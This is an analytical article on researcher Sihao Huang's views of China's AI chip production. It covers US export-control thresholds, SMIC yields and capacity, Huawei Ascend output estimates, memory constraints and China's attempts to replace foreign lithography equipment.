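# Sihao Huang on China's Capacity to Make AI Chips

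## Huang's assessment and the export controls behind it

Sihao Huang, a researcher on semiconductor and AI policy, argued between 2023 and early 2025 that China could make usable AI chips, but not enough of them. In his account, Chinese factories can produce AI chips of the "7-nanometre" generation, which other countries reached around 2018, but too many of the chips fail and total output is small. The factories depend on machines bought abroad before export controls cut off the supply, and Huang expected this limited stock of machines to cap Chinese output for some years. He was much less sure about the period after about 2030, when China might have its own advanced machines or a way to do without them. If he was right, Chinese companies would struggle to assemble the very large groups of chips used to train the most capable AI models.

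Sihao Huang's profile page at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative lists a degree in physics and electrical engineering from MIT, research in Beijing on China's semiconductor industrial policy, and a doctorate in progress at Oxford. He did the Beijing research in the academic year 2022–23. By mid-2024 he was also a fellow at RAND, an American policy research organisation, where he worked on semiconductor policy.

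Huang's public record on Chinese chips is short. Huang and Drexel (2023) described unexpected Chinese progress in advanced processors and called for tighter controls on the technology behind them in *China goes on the offensive in the chip war*, an essay published in Foreign Affairs that October. The fullest statement of Huang's views is a long interview he gave to the podcast 80,000 Hours in July 2024. In January 2025 he co-wrote an essay about the Chinese AI company DeepSeek with Lennart Heim, who works on the governance of computing power. No later text by Huang on Chinese chips has come to light, so his latest known assessment dates from that month.

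### How an AI accelerator is made

An AI accelerator, such as Nvidia's H100, is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Manufacturing starts with a wafer, a polished disc of silicon typically 300 millimetres across. The factory coats the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto the coating. Other machines then etch material away along the pattern, deposit new material, or fire ions into the silicon to change how it conducts electricity. After dozens of these cycles, the wafer carries a grid of identical circuits. The factory then saws it into individual chips, called dies.

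A process node is a generation of chipmaking technology. The name, such as 7 or 3 nanometres, no longer corresponds to any one measurement on the chip, but smaller numbers still mean more transistors per square millimetre and less energy per operation.

The wavelength of the light a factory uses largely determines how fine a pattern it can print. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use wavelengths down to 193 nanometres, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5. A factory with only DUV machines can reach 7 nanometres by printing a single layer in several passes. But each pass takes machine time and has to line up almost perfectly with the one before, so output falls and errors accumulate. Huang's rule of thumb is that anything below five nanometres pretty much requires EUV. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and it cannot sell them to China.

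Yield, the share of dies on a wafer that work, matters more for AI chips than for most others because AI chips are so big. In the simplest model, defects fall on the wafer at random and the yield is e^(−AD), where A is the area of the die and D is the average number of fatal defects per unit of area. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, so about 63 fit on a wafer. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the model gives a yield of 44%, or about 28 good dies. Tripling the defect density to 0.3 cuts the yield to 9%, or five or six good dies. Real factories do better because designers include spare cores (the units that do the arithmetic) so that faulty ones can be switched off. The H100 ships with 132 of the 144 core groups on its die active.

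In the last stage, packaging, the manufacturer mounts the logic die, which does the arithmetic, beside stacks of memory chips called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Thousands of short connections join the stacks to the logic die. The memory must be fast because the logic die sits idle until data arrives.

### From Huawei to the October 2023 rules

The United States first targeted individual companies. Huang dates this to 2017 or 2018 and names Huawei, the telecommunications and electronics maker. That is a little early, since the order against ZTE, a smaller rival, came in April 2018 and the restrictions on Huawei began in May 2019. Successively tighter restrictions effectively cut Huawei off from 5G technology, according to *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, an analysis from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The American and Dutch governments then blocked the sale of EUV machines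 to China.

On 7 October 2022 the controls widened from individual companies to China as a whole, and AI became their main target. Half of the new rules dealt with production, extending the restrictions from EUV to older lithography equipment that could still make 7- and 5-nanometre chips, and to other tools and materials. The other half stopped Nvidia from selling China its best accelerators, the A100 and the H100.

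Under the chip rule, a chip needed a licence only if its arithmetic performance reached 4,800 on the scale explained below and its connections to other chips carried at least 600 gigabytes per second. Huang explains that the rule covered connection speed because it determined how well a buyer could join thousands of chips into one training cluster. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the arithmetic performance of the A100 and H100 but had slower connections. Chinese laboratories still built efficient training clusters out of them. Heim and Huang argue that real restrictions on AI chips began only in October 2023, when the US government closed this gap. On that view, what Chinese companies trained on H800s is weak evidence about whether the controls work.

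The October 2023 revision dropped the condition about links and relied on two measures of the chip itself:

Total processing performance = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of the numbers used

Performance density = total processing performance ÷ area of the logic die (in square millimetres)

Multiplying by bit length makes speeds in different number formats comparable, since a chip can typically do twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Nvidia's specification for the H100 is 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a total of 989 × 16 = 15,824. Dividing by the die area of 814 square millimetres gives a density of 19.4. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on a die of 826 square millimetres, so its total is 4,992 and its density is 6.0. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the revision, performs 148 trillion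 on a die the size of the H100's, so its total is 2,368 and its density is 2.9.

| Chip | Total processing performance | Performance density | Link speed (GB/s) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | No licence | Licence |
| H100 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 400 | No licence | Licence |
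| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | No licence | No licence |

Under the revised rule, a chip needs a licence if its total processing performance is at least 4,800, or if it is at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. The density test is meant to stop buyers from getting the same power by using more small chips. A second, lower tier covers chips with a total of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a total of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Exporters of these chips at first only had to notify the government. The H20 falls outside both tiers, with a total performance 32 points below the second tier's 2,400 threshold.

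Huang told 80,000 Hours that the H800 "has some of the cores disabled" compared with the H100. This misdescribes the difference between the two chips, which both have 132 active core groups and run the kinds of arithmetic used in AI at the same speed. Nvidia slowed the H800's links and cut its double-precision arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation but hardly at all for AI. Huang had mentioned the slower links a moment earlier, so this looks like a slip of the tongue, and he and Heim correctly write in their joint essay that the two chips performed similarly for DeepSeek's work. The remark would fit the H20 better, since Nvidia cut that chip's arithmetic speed to 15% of the H100's.

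Nvidia did not cut back the H20's memory, because neither formula includes it. The H20 moves 4.0 terabytes per second between memory and logic die, against 3.35 for the H100. That helps a great deal when a finished model answers questions, because the chip has to read through the model's parameters to produce each fragment of a word, and with few users at a time the reading takes longer than the arithmetic. A model that fills 70 gigabytes takes about 21 milliseconds to read on an H100 and 17.5 on an H20, so the chip that the rule allowed was slightly better for this purpose. Heim and Huang thought this a growing problem, because newer methods of improving models depend on having existing models generate large amounts of text. They also thought it inconsistent that Nvidia could still sell high-bandwidth memory to China attached to an H20 after the United States restricted exports of that memory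 in December 2024.

### What the controls are for

Huang told 80,000 Hours that the controls should keep from China the capabilities that threaten human rights or American national security, but should not slow the Chinese economy. He said Chinese companies should still be able to run TikTok and recommend products to shoppers. He conceded that the line between harmful and harmless capabilities is hard to draw and moves whenever the methods of training and running models change.

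Others interpret the policy differently from Huang. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* says the policy aims to cut off China's access to the future of AI and high-performance computing and prevent it from obtaining or making substitutes. It says weaker chips are still sold to China because they bring in revenue for American companies, whereas Huang says it is because their uses are harmless. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), published by the law firm, describes an effort to limit Chinese access to computing power for frontier models, including civilian ones.

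In the same interview, Huang gave a second reason that is hard to reconcile with his first. He said the controls had given the United States a lead over China that allowed it to take its time regulating AI without worrying about being overtaken. Keeping that lead requires holding back China's commercial laboratories as well, since the cluster that trains a shopping assistant can also train a model for cyberattacks, and limits on chip speed can't distinguish between the two uses. Such limits can make the largest training runs slower and more expensive, whatever their purpose, and Huang's argument about quantities depends on that effect.

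### The rules in late 2026

The US government has changed its export controls more than once since Huang's last text, and not always in the direction he wanted. In April 2025 it began to require a licence for the H20, and by that summer it had agreed to grant such licences. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200 in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to the legal news service JD Supra. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, so its total processing performance is also about 15,800, nearly seven times the H20's.

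In January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, changed how it reviews licences for exports to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for the H200 and lesser chips already on sale in the United States. The ceiling for this review is a total processing performance of 21,000. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before export, and the Chinese buyer must have procedures for screening its customers. The law firm Covington says in *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) that the presumption of refusal remains for chips that come to China from third countries or are transferred within China. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remain off limits. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute in June 2026,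 called this the administration's topline policy but complained that enforcement had drifted.

Sales under the new policy started slowly. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress on 14 July that exports of the H200 had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The Chinese government was also rationing the chips. James (2026) reported in August, in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, that it had approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, but that most of each company's US allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland.

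Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping them and had no plans to resume. Reuters reported her remarks, which appear in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Kress gave no reason, but a new American ban seems unlikely to be the cause, because within days Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

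Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries without importing them. Heim and Huang noted that DeepSeek could use foreign cloud providers without restriction. They hoped that the Diffusion Framework, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration, would close some of the loopholes in the controls. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the scheme, and it has now formally withdrawn most of it. A narrower rule replaced the scheme and has been in force since 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) presented this rule as a way to stop companies from getting round the controls through data centres in third countries.

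Under this rule an exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Morrison Foerster put the threshold at a combined total processing performance of 12 million, at one site or across linked ones, which equals about 760 H100s. The 2,000 H800s on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model come to almost 32 million, more than twice the threshold, so a rented cluster of that size would need a licence. The rule also requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the government fears diversion to China, though it exempts qualifying American companies there. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

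## How good China's AI chips are and how many it can make

Huang told 80,000 Hours in July 2024 that the best AI chips China could make were closer to Nvidia's A100 than to its H100 or the B100, Nvidia's latest generation at the time. The Chinese chips were made at 7 nanometres. He thought it quite plausible that China would reach 5 nanometres or less at some point, but said the question was at what yield. He also estimated that China produced between a tenth and a hundredth as many wafers at 7 nanometres or below as the rest of the world, and he expected a gap of that size to last for at least a few years.

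The interview's passages about chips mention Huawei, but not its Ascend line of AI accelerators or SMIC, the Shanghai company that manufactures its chips. Huang also did not say there whether Chinese accelerators depend on foreign memory. The evidence on these subjects comes from other people, and most of it dates from after the interview.

### How SMIC makes 7-nanometre chips

SMIC has been making 7-nanometre chips since July 2021, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. The process became widely known in August 2023, when Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a phone whose main processor SMIC had made with it.

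SMIC has to do this with DUV machines, whose light is too coarse for the finest parts of the chip. The closest spacing that a lithography machine can print in one exposure follows from a simple formula:

Smallest half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, the numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and k cannot go below 0.25. SMIC's best DUV machines have a numerical aperture of 1.35, so their smallest possible half-pitch is 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 36 nanometres. They can therefore print one line every 72 nanometres at best, but the finest wires on a 7-nanometre chip repeat about every 40. For an EUV machine with a numerical aperture of 0.33, the smallest possible half-pitch is about 10 nanometres.

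A factory without EUV therefore makes its finest layers in stages. It can split the pattern between two masks (the stencils that carry the circuit pattern) and print the second set of lines in the gaps between the first. Or it can print widely spaced ridges, coat them with a thin film, etch the film away everywhere except on the sides of the ridges, and remove the ridges. Each ridge leaves two thin lines, and repeating the process doubles the number again. Further exposures cut the lines to length.

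Besides the extra time on the lithography machine, this takes a lot more etching and deposition, which helps explain why CSIS found that SMIC in 2024 was short of machines for those steps and for inspection, and not of lithography machines. Yield suffers too. A die must survive every step, so the survival rates multiply and the defect densities of the steps add up:

Yield = e^(−A × (D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + …))

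The method can still work commercially. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, used DUV for its first 7-nanometre chips in 2018 and brought in EUV for later versions.

### Why Huawei made its dies smaller

Huawei's main accelerator of 2025, the Ascend 910C, joins two dies of about 665 square millimetres in one package. Its successor, the Ascend 950, joins two of only about 400, according to the research group Epoch AI. The yield formula shows what Huawei gains. With 0.2 fatal defects per square centimetre, a figure chosen here for illustration, one wafer gives:

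| | 665 mm² dies (910C) | 400 mm² dies (950) |
|---|---|---|
| Dies per wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Yield | e^(−0.2 × 6.65) = 26% | e^(−0.2 × 4.00) = 45% |
| Good dies | 21 | 64 |
| Two-die accelerators | 10 | 32 |

The smaller die triples the number of accelerators per wafer, but on Epoch AI's figures a 950 has a little under two-thirds of the arithmetic speed of a 910C, so computing power per wafer roughly doubles. Yield is the likely reason for the change, because many of the 910C's dies came from TSMC and the 950 has to rely much more on SMIC. However, the 950 also uses a newer SMIC process, and new processes usually start with more defects. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) also describes smaller dies with advanced packaging as a way for Chinese companies to reach reasonable yields and large volumes.

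Sources disagree about SMIC's real yields. In early 2025 CSIS heard from people in the industry that about 20% of the 910-series dies were fully functional, while the Financial Times reported 40%. Under the formula, these yields correspond to 0.24 and 0.14 defects per square centimetre. CSIS suggests that the newspaper's sources may have counted partly faulty dies that still run at reduced speed.

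The yield of Huawei's phone processors, which CSIS puts at 50 to 70%, offers a rough check on the estimates for AI dies. On a phone die of 137 square millimetres, 0.24 defects per square centimetre would give a yield of 72%, and 0.14 would give 83%. The lower yield estimate for AI dies therefore fits better, although it comes from the same organisation as the phone figure. For comparison, about 41.5% of Nvidia's dies were free of defects when it moved to TSMC's 7-nanometre process in 2020.

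### How the chips compare with Nvidia's

When Huang gave his interview, Huawei's best accelerator was the Ascend 910B, which has one die, while the 910C has two of the same kind. Epoch AI's totals imply that each die performs about 390 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That is a quarter faster than the A100 and two-fifths as fast as the H100, so Huang's comparison was right, though it slightly understated the 910B's speed.

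Huawei's 910C came close to the H100 on paper, but three years later and with over 60% more silicon. In practice it is further behind. According to CSIS, DeepSeek reportedly found that the 910C delivered about 60% of an H100's performance when running finished models and was unattractive for training new ones.

| Chip | Year | Arithmetic speed (H100 = 1) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
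| A100 | 2020 | 0.32 | 80 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 2022 | 1.00 | 80 | 3.35 |
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | about 0.79 | 128 | 3.2 |
| Ascend 950PR | early 2026 | 0.51 | 128 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | late 2026 | 0.51 | 144 | 4.0 |

Huawei's published plans show it following its best chip with a slower one, the 950, which is an odd thing for a company to do. Chris McGuire, a former US official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, drew attention to this and suggested in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that SMIC was struggling to make powerful dies in quantity, and that TSMC might have made most or even all of the earlier ones. The 950's performance density, the measure used in the export rules, is about 10, still between the A100's 6 and the H100's 19.

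Nvidia's newer B300 performs 13.5 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, nearly seven times the 950's 2 quadrillion. AI companies increasingly run models using 4-bit numbers. The B300 probably costs about twice as much as the 950, so its performance per dollar is about three times as high.

SMIC has got part of the way from 7 to 5 nanometres. Epoch AI puts its newest process in mass production, N+3, at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with around 91 million for TSMC's first 7-nanometre process and around 138 million for its 5-nanometre process, which has been in mass production since 2020. SMIC's next process, N+4, should reach 137 million, and Huawei will probably use it for the Ascend 970 in late 2028. That would put China about eight years behind TSMC at this density. Huang's question about yield has no public answer because neither SMIC nor Huawei publishes the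 figures.

In September 2025, Huawei announced plans to follow its 950 chip with the 960 and the 970. Epoch AI and McGuire both compared these chips with Nvidia's and found that Nvidia's best chip would be about 17 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027. Those comparisons are now out of date because Huawei brought the training version of the 960 forward by three quarters in September 2026 (Peddie 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). It should now come out in the first quarter of 2027, and Huawei plans for it to be twice as fast as the 950. If the 960 arrives on time, Nvidia's Rubin chip would be about nine times as fast as Huawei's best in 2027, which is still a wider gap than today's.

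In the longer term, Huawei wants to stack one layer of logic on top of another, which it calls LogicFolding. It is starting with phone chips because smaller dies are less likely to have defects, and it plans the first stacked Ascend for 2030. Epoch AI calculates that at a defect density where 70% of phone dies work, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would. If the factory stacked untested dies in pairs, about half of the phone-die pairs would work, compared with about 1% of the large-die pairs.

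### SMIC's wafers and TSMC's dies

SMIC does not say how many 7-nanometre wafers it makes. CSIS put the number at 20,000 a month in early 2025 and reported that the company was aiming for 50,000 by the end of that year. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) gave estimates they called conservative for wafers at 7 nanometres and below: 45,000 a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027.

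AI chips get only part of this capacity. Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips* reports that Huawei has shipped over 100 million products with its own Kirin processors since 2023, and McGuire puts Huawei's phone chips at more than 50 million a year. A wafer holds about 460 dies of 137 square millimetres, so at a yield of 60%, 50 million phone chips would take roughly 15,000 wafers a month. That is three-quarters of SMIC's capacity on the CSIS figure for early 2025, and a quarter of the 60,000 wafers a month estimated for 2026.

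Other chip designers want the rest of SMIC's 7nm capacity. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) argues that this capacity limits China more immediately than its ability to design chips does. Across all its processes, including older ones, SMIC ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026).

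Huawei's output up to 2025 is a poor guide to what SMIC can do, because a large share of the dies came from TSMC in Taiwan. Huawei ordered them through shell companies, in breach of the export controls. Government officials told CSIS that Huawei obtained more than 2 million dies this way, and Patel and colleagues estimate more than 2.9 million. Each 910C uses two dies and about three-quarters of 910Cs survive packaging, so 2.9 million dies are enough for nearly 1.1 million of them. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly single-die 910Bs, and was on course to ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. Those chips would need about 2.4 million dies, allowing for packaging losses. TSMC could therefore have supplied all the dies, although Patel and colleagues believe that SMIC made many of them. They expected the TSMC dies to run out by the middle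 of 2026.

### Memory as a separate limit

Patel and colleagues argued that by the end of 2025 high-bandwidth memory would replace SMIC as the constraint on Ascend production. Chinese companies had bought about 13 million stacks of this memory abroad, mostly from Samsung. About 7 million of them arrived in the month between the announcement of American controls in December 2024 and the date they took effect. A 910C needs eight stacks, so the 13 million were enough for about 1.6 million chips. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was only starting to produce its own stacks. Patel and colleagues expected it to make about 2 million in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs.

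Huawei partly got round the problem by giving the 950PR a slower kind of memory, probably close to the type used in phones, which CXMT already makes in volume. The chip is meant for reading a user's prompt. A model can process the whole prompt at once, so the arithmetic takes longer than fetching data from memory. Huawei keeps its scarce high-bandwidth memory for the 950DT, which generates the answers. Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models and large-scale use.

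For 2026 Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends:

- 750,000 950PRs with the slower memory
- 430,000 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory
- 240,000 950DTs with Chinese high-bandwidth memory
- 80,000 950DTs with smuggled memory

Epoch AI concedes that its number for smuggled memory is speculative. Its estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory closely matches the earlier forecast, but this only weakly confirms the forecast because Epoch AI took some of its inputs from SemiAnalysis.

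Memory and SMIC's capacity can limit chip production at the same time. Huawei has the most influence over SMIC, so it may run out of memory first while smaller designers cannot get wafers. Every 950PR that Huawei makes without high-bandwidth memory still needs two dies from SMIC.

### High and low estimates of output

Published estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differ by a factor of four. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* cites one of the lower estimates, from a Bloomberg report, and McGuire cites a still lower figure from the US Commerce Department.

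| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 | – |
| Bloomberg (910C only) | about 300,000 | 600,000 |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | about 300,000 without more foreign memory |

The estimates differ partly because some count dies and others count finished chips. Each 910C uses two dies, so a million dies make only half a million 910Cs, and fewer after packaging losses. McGuire also cites a SemiAnalysis estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025. That is close to Patel and colleagues' forecast for 2026 but far below their figure for 2025.

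The rest comes mostly from three percentages that outsiders have to guess. In ChinaTalk's interview *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, McGuire guessed generously that 30% of dies work, 75% of packages survive, and half of SMIC's 7-nanometre capacity goes to AI chips. His pessimistic guesses were 10%, 50% and 25%. At 45,000 wafers a month and 80 dies per wafer, SMIC would make 43 million dies a year, enough for 21.6 million two-die chips if all that capacity went to AI chips and every die and package worked. The generous guesses leave 2.4 million chips and the pessimistic ones 270,000, a ninefold difference from the same number of wafers.

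The higher estimates now look better supported. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei itself expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. Huawei says it has deployed more than 1,000 "supernodes" of 910Cs, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If each has the full 384 chips, the total is at least 384,000, but it may include chips from both years, so it could also be consistent with the lower estimates.

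Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, admitted in September 2026 that the company could not meet demand for its AI chips even within China, according to SETN's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市*. Huawei also cut the planned size of its 960 supernode from 15,488 chips to 4,096, which experts attributed to shortages of production capacity and high-bandwidth memory.

### One order of magnitude or two

Huang's estimate compared wafer output, and that gap has probably shrunk. McGuire told ChinaTalk that TSMC makes 17 million wafers a year across all its processes. If between a quarter and a half of them are at 7 nanometres or below, TSMC makes 350,000 to 700,000 of these a month. That would have been 18 to 35 times SMIC's earlier 20,000 a month, well within Huang's range, but it is only 6 to 12 times 60,000 a month. Including Samsung and Intel would raise the ratio somewhat. So would TSMC's growth, since TechNode's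 *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026) describes an expansion at 2 nanometres alone that exceeds SMIC's entire output at 7. But a gap of two orders of magnitude is no longer credible, because even TSMC's total output across all processes is only 24 times 60,000 a month.

| Measure, 2026 | China | Comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers at 7 nm or below, per month | 60,000 (SMIC) | 350,000–700,000 (TSMC, assumed share) | 6–12 |
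| AI accelerators | 1.5 million (Huawei) | 5.9 million (Nvidia) | 4 |
| Computing power, in H100s | 880,000 (Huawei) | 23 million (Nvidia) | 26 |
| The same, with only Chinese high-bandwidth memory | about 120,000 (Huawei) | 23 million (Nvidia) | about 190 |

By number of chips, Huawei is less than one order of magnitude behind Nvidia on Epoch AI's figures. Computing power is a better measure of what China can do with the chips, and by that measure "one or two orders of magnitude" is still accurate. That conclusion depends little on whose estimate of Huawei's output is right, since McGuire calculated that even 2 million Ascends in 2026 would provide only 4% of Nvidia's computing power. Including other Chinese designers also changes little. Epoch AI assumes Huawei accounts for 80% of China's production, which would bring the national total to about 1.1 million H100s, and the rest of the world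 also has Google's and AMD's chips.

The last row matters more as the foreign stockpiles run down. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory to stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Under very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, less than Nvidia's output in 2026.

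## Foreign equipment and the attempt to replace it

Huang based his forecast of low Chinese output on the supply of machines. He told 80,000 Hours that China had stockpiled lithography machines and other equipment from the Netherlands, the United States and Japan before the controls tightened in 2022 and 2023. He said China could not build comparable machines for at least a few years, and he saw this as a "pretty hard cap" on the largest clusters it could build with only domestic chips.

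The argument makes two assumptions that now look doubtful: that imports had largely stopped, and that factories would run out of lithography machines before anything else.

### Imports after the controls

China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, by the research groups AI Futures Project and The Substrate. The restrictions blocked many of the more advanced models and limited which factories could legally import machines, but did not end the trade. China accounted for 41% of ASML's system sales in 2024, after the restrictions had tightened, and 33% in 2025, as Tom's Hardware (2026) reported in August.

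The share has since dropped to 20%, but this exaggerates the fall in Chinese purchases because ASML's total sales have grown so much, from €28.3 billion in 2024 to an expected €43 to 45 billion in 2026. If machines make up the same part of the total in both years, purchases have fallen by only about a quarter:

(0.20 × 44) ÷ (0.41 × 28.3) = 0.76

Most of these machines print older types of chip or memory, but some could also make 7-nanometre chips, and SMIC needs few of them. ASML's best immersion machine (a DUV machine with a film of water between lens and wafer, which sharpens the image) handles 330 wafers an hour, or about 143,000 exposures a month if it runs 60% of the time. If each 7-nanometre wafer takes 50 exposures, SMIC's estimated 60,000 wafers a month would require 21 of these machines, or 42 if they were half as fast. Even 42 is less than a quarter of the number China imported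 in those four years.

This fits the CSIS finding that SMIC was not short of lithography machines in 2024. Chinese suppliers have made the most progress in equipment other than lithography. By 2025 they had over 40% of the domestic market in etching and deposition and 25% in measurement, but only 18% in lithography. Their share of all equipment purchases rose from about 10% to 35% in three years. Since the end of 2025, the government has required factories to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from Chinese companies. These figures cover all kinds of factories, so the domestic share on SMIC's most advanced lines may well be lower.

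Huang treated China's stock of chipmaking machines as a hard cap on production, but that stock was never fixed. Estimates of SMIC's 7-nanometre capacity tripled between early 2025 and 2026. The estimates come from different organisations, but growth on that scale is hard to reconcile with a hard cap. Equipment still limits how fast China can expand, though this is a weaker claim than Huang's.

The stock could also shrink, because lithography machines need spare parts and regular maintenance. The MATCH Act, which members of the US Congress introduced in April 2026, would ban selling immersion machines to SMIC, Huawei and three other Chinese chipmakers, and servicing machines they already own. It was still a bill in August. Chinese factories have been preparing for such a ban by hiring independent engineers and buying parts on the grey market.

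### What it takes to copy an EUV machine

An EUV machine makes its light by firing lasers at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second. According to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), this produces a plasma at 200,000 degrees Celsius. Glass and even air absorb the light the plasma gives off, so the machine works in a vacuum and focuses the light with mirrors instead of lenses.

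The mirrors absorb light too. The best coatings reflect about 70% of it, and the light bounces about 11 times on its way to the wafer, counting the mask, which is itself a mirror:

Share of light that reaches the wafer = 0.70¹¹ = 2%

If each mirror reflected 65%, the share would be 0.9%, so slightly worse mirrors would cut the light by more than half. The mirrors also have to be almost atomically flat. The stage that carries the wafer has to position it to within nanometres while moving with an acceleration that Huang compares to a jet fighter's.

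Huang's main argument is that each of these parts depends on other industries, so China would have to indigenise "an entire advanced economy". To make the mirrors, China needs polishing machines, which need bearings and linear-motion parts that he thought German and Japanese companies made better. The chip factory also needs photoresist, an ultra-pure chemical that it develops together with the chemical producer and the lithography company. The suppliers are spread over Japan, Germany, South Korea, Taiwan, the Netherlands and the United States, and China would have to reproduce them all domestically with about a sixth of American GDP per head.

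The scale of ASML's supply chain supports Huang's view. According to the AI Futures Project, ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers, and each EUV machine has more than 100,000 components. Tom's Hardware reported that Wang Yangyuan, a co-founder of SMIC, has called ASML "merely the integrator" of its suppliers' work.

Huang estimated that developing EUV cost $10 to $20 billion and the Apollo programme around $500 billion. He concluded that China could build EUV machines if it really wanted to, but that doing so would be very expensive and take a very long time. His Apollo figure is too high, as the programme cost about $26 billion at the time, or roughly $260 billion in 2020 prices. Developing EUV would still cost less than a tenth of that, and China can afford it, having spent $49.5 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024 alone.

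But the comparison with Apollo does not support the rest of Huang's conclusion. If EUV costs only $10 to $20 billion, that is not much for China. The high cost would have to come from rebuilding the suppliers, which ASML never had to do and for which Huang gave no figure. Apollo is also weak evidence of how long the work would take. The United States landed on the Moon eight years after President Kennedy set the goal, and had to succeed only a few times. ASML built its first prototype in 2001 but did not reach commercial chip production until 2019, because its machines have to print wafer after wafer with almost no errors.

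### The Big Fund and the Wuhan factory

Huang had little doubt that the Chinese government would keep paying. It does so mainly through a national semiconductor investment fund known as the Big Fund. He told 80,000 Hours that the fund's three rounds had put more than $100 billion into the industry. His Foreign Affairs (2023) essay with Drexel gives lower figures of $19 billion, $27 billion and a planned $40 billion. The third round is now worth $47.5 billion, which brings the total to about $94 billion. Guangdong, Shanghai and other local governments have their own funds, which could easily account for the difference.

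Local governments competed to host a Chinese rival to TSMC, and Huang's example of the resulting waste is HSMC, a company in Wuhan that promised 7- and 5-nanometre chips. He said one founder was an alcohol dealer and the other had only an elementary school education. HSMC bought a lithography machine from ASML, unveiled it at a ceremony and then used it to get a bank loan. The company collapsed, and Huang thought the city had lost between $2 billion and $8 billion. He said HSMC had "claimed" to have a research chief from TSMC on board. Chiang Shang-yi, who had run TSMC's research, was in fact HSMC's chief executive for about a year.

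In the corruption crackdown that followed, the authorities jailed the head of Tsinghua Unigroup, one of the Big Fund's most important partners. For Huang, the important signal was the larger third round that the government then launched, which shifted the main focus from chip design to replacing foreign suppliers. He and Drexel wrote that China's efforts "need not be perfectly efficient to be ultimately effective". But Huang saw limits, because much of the money comes from local governments whose finances were weak in 2024.

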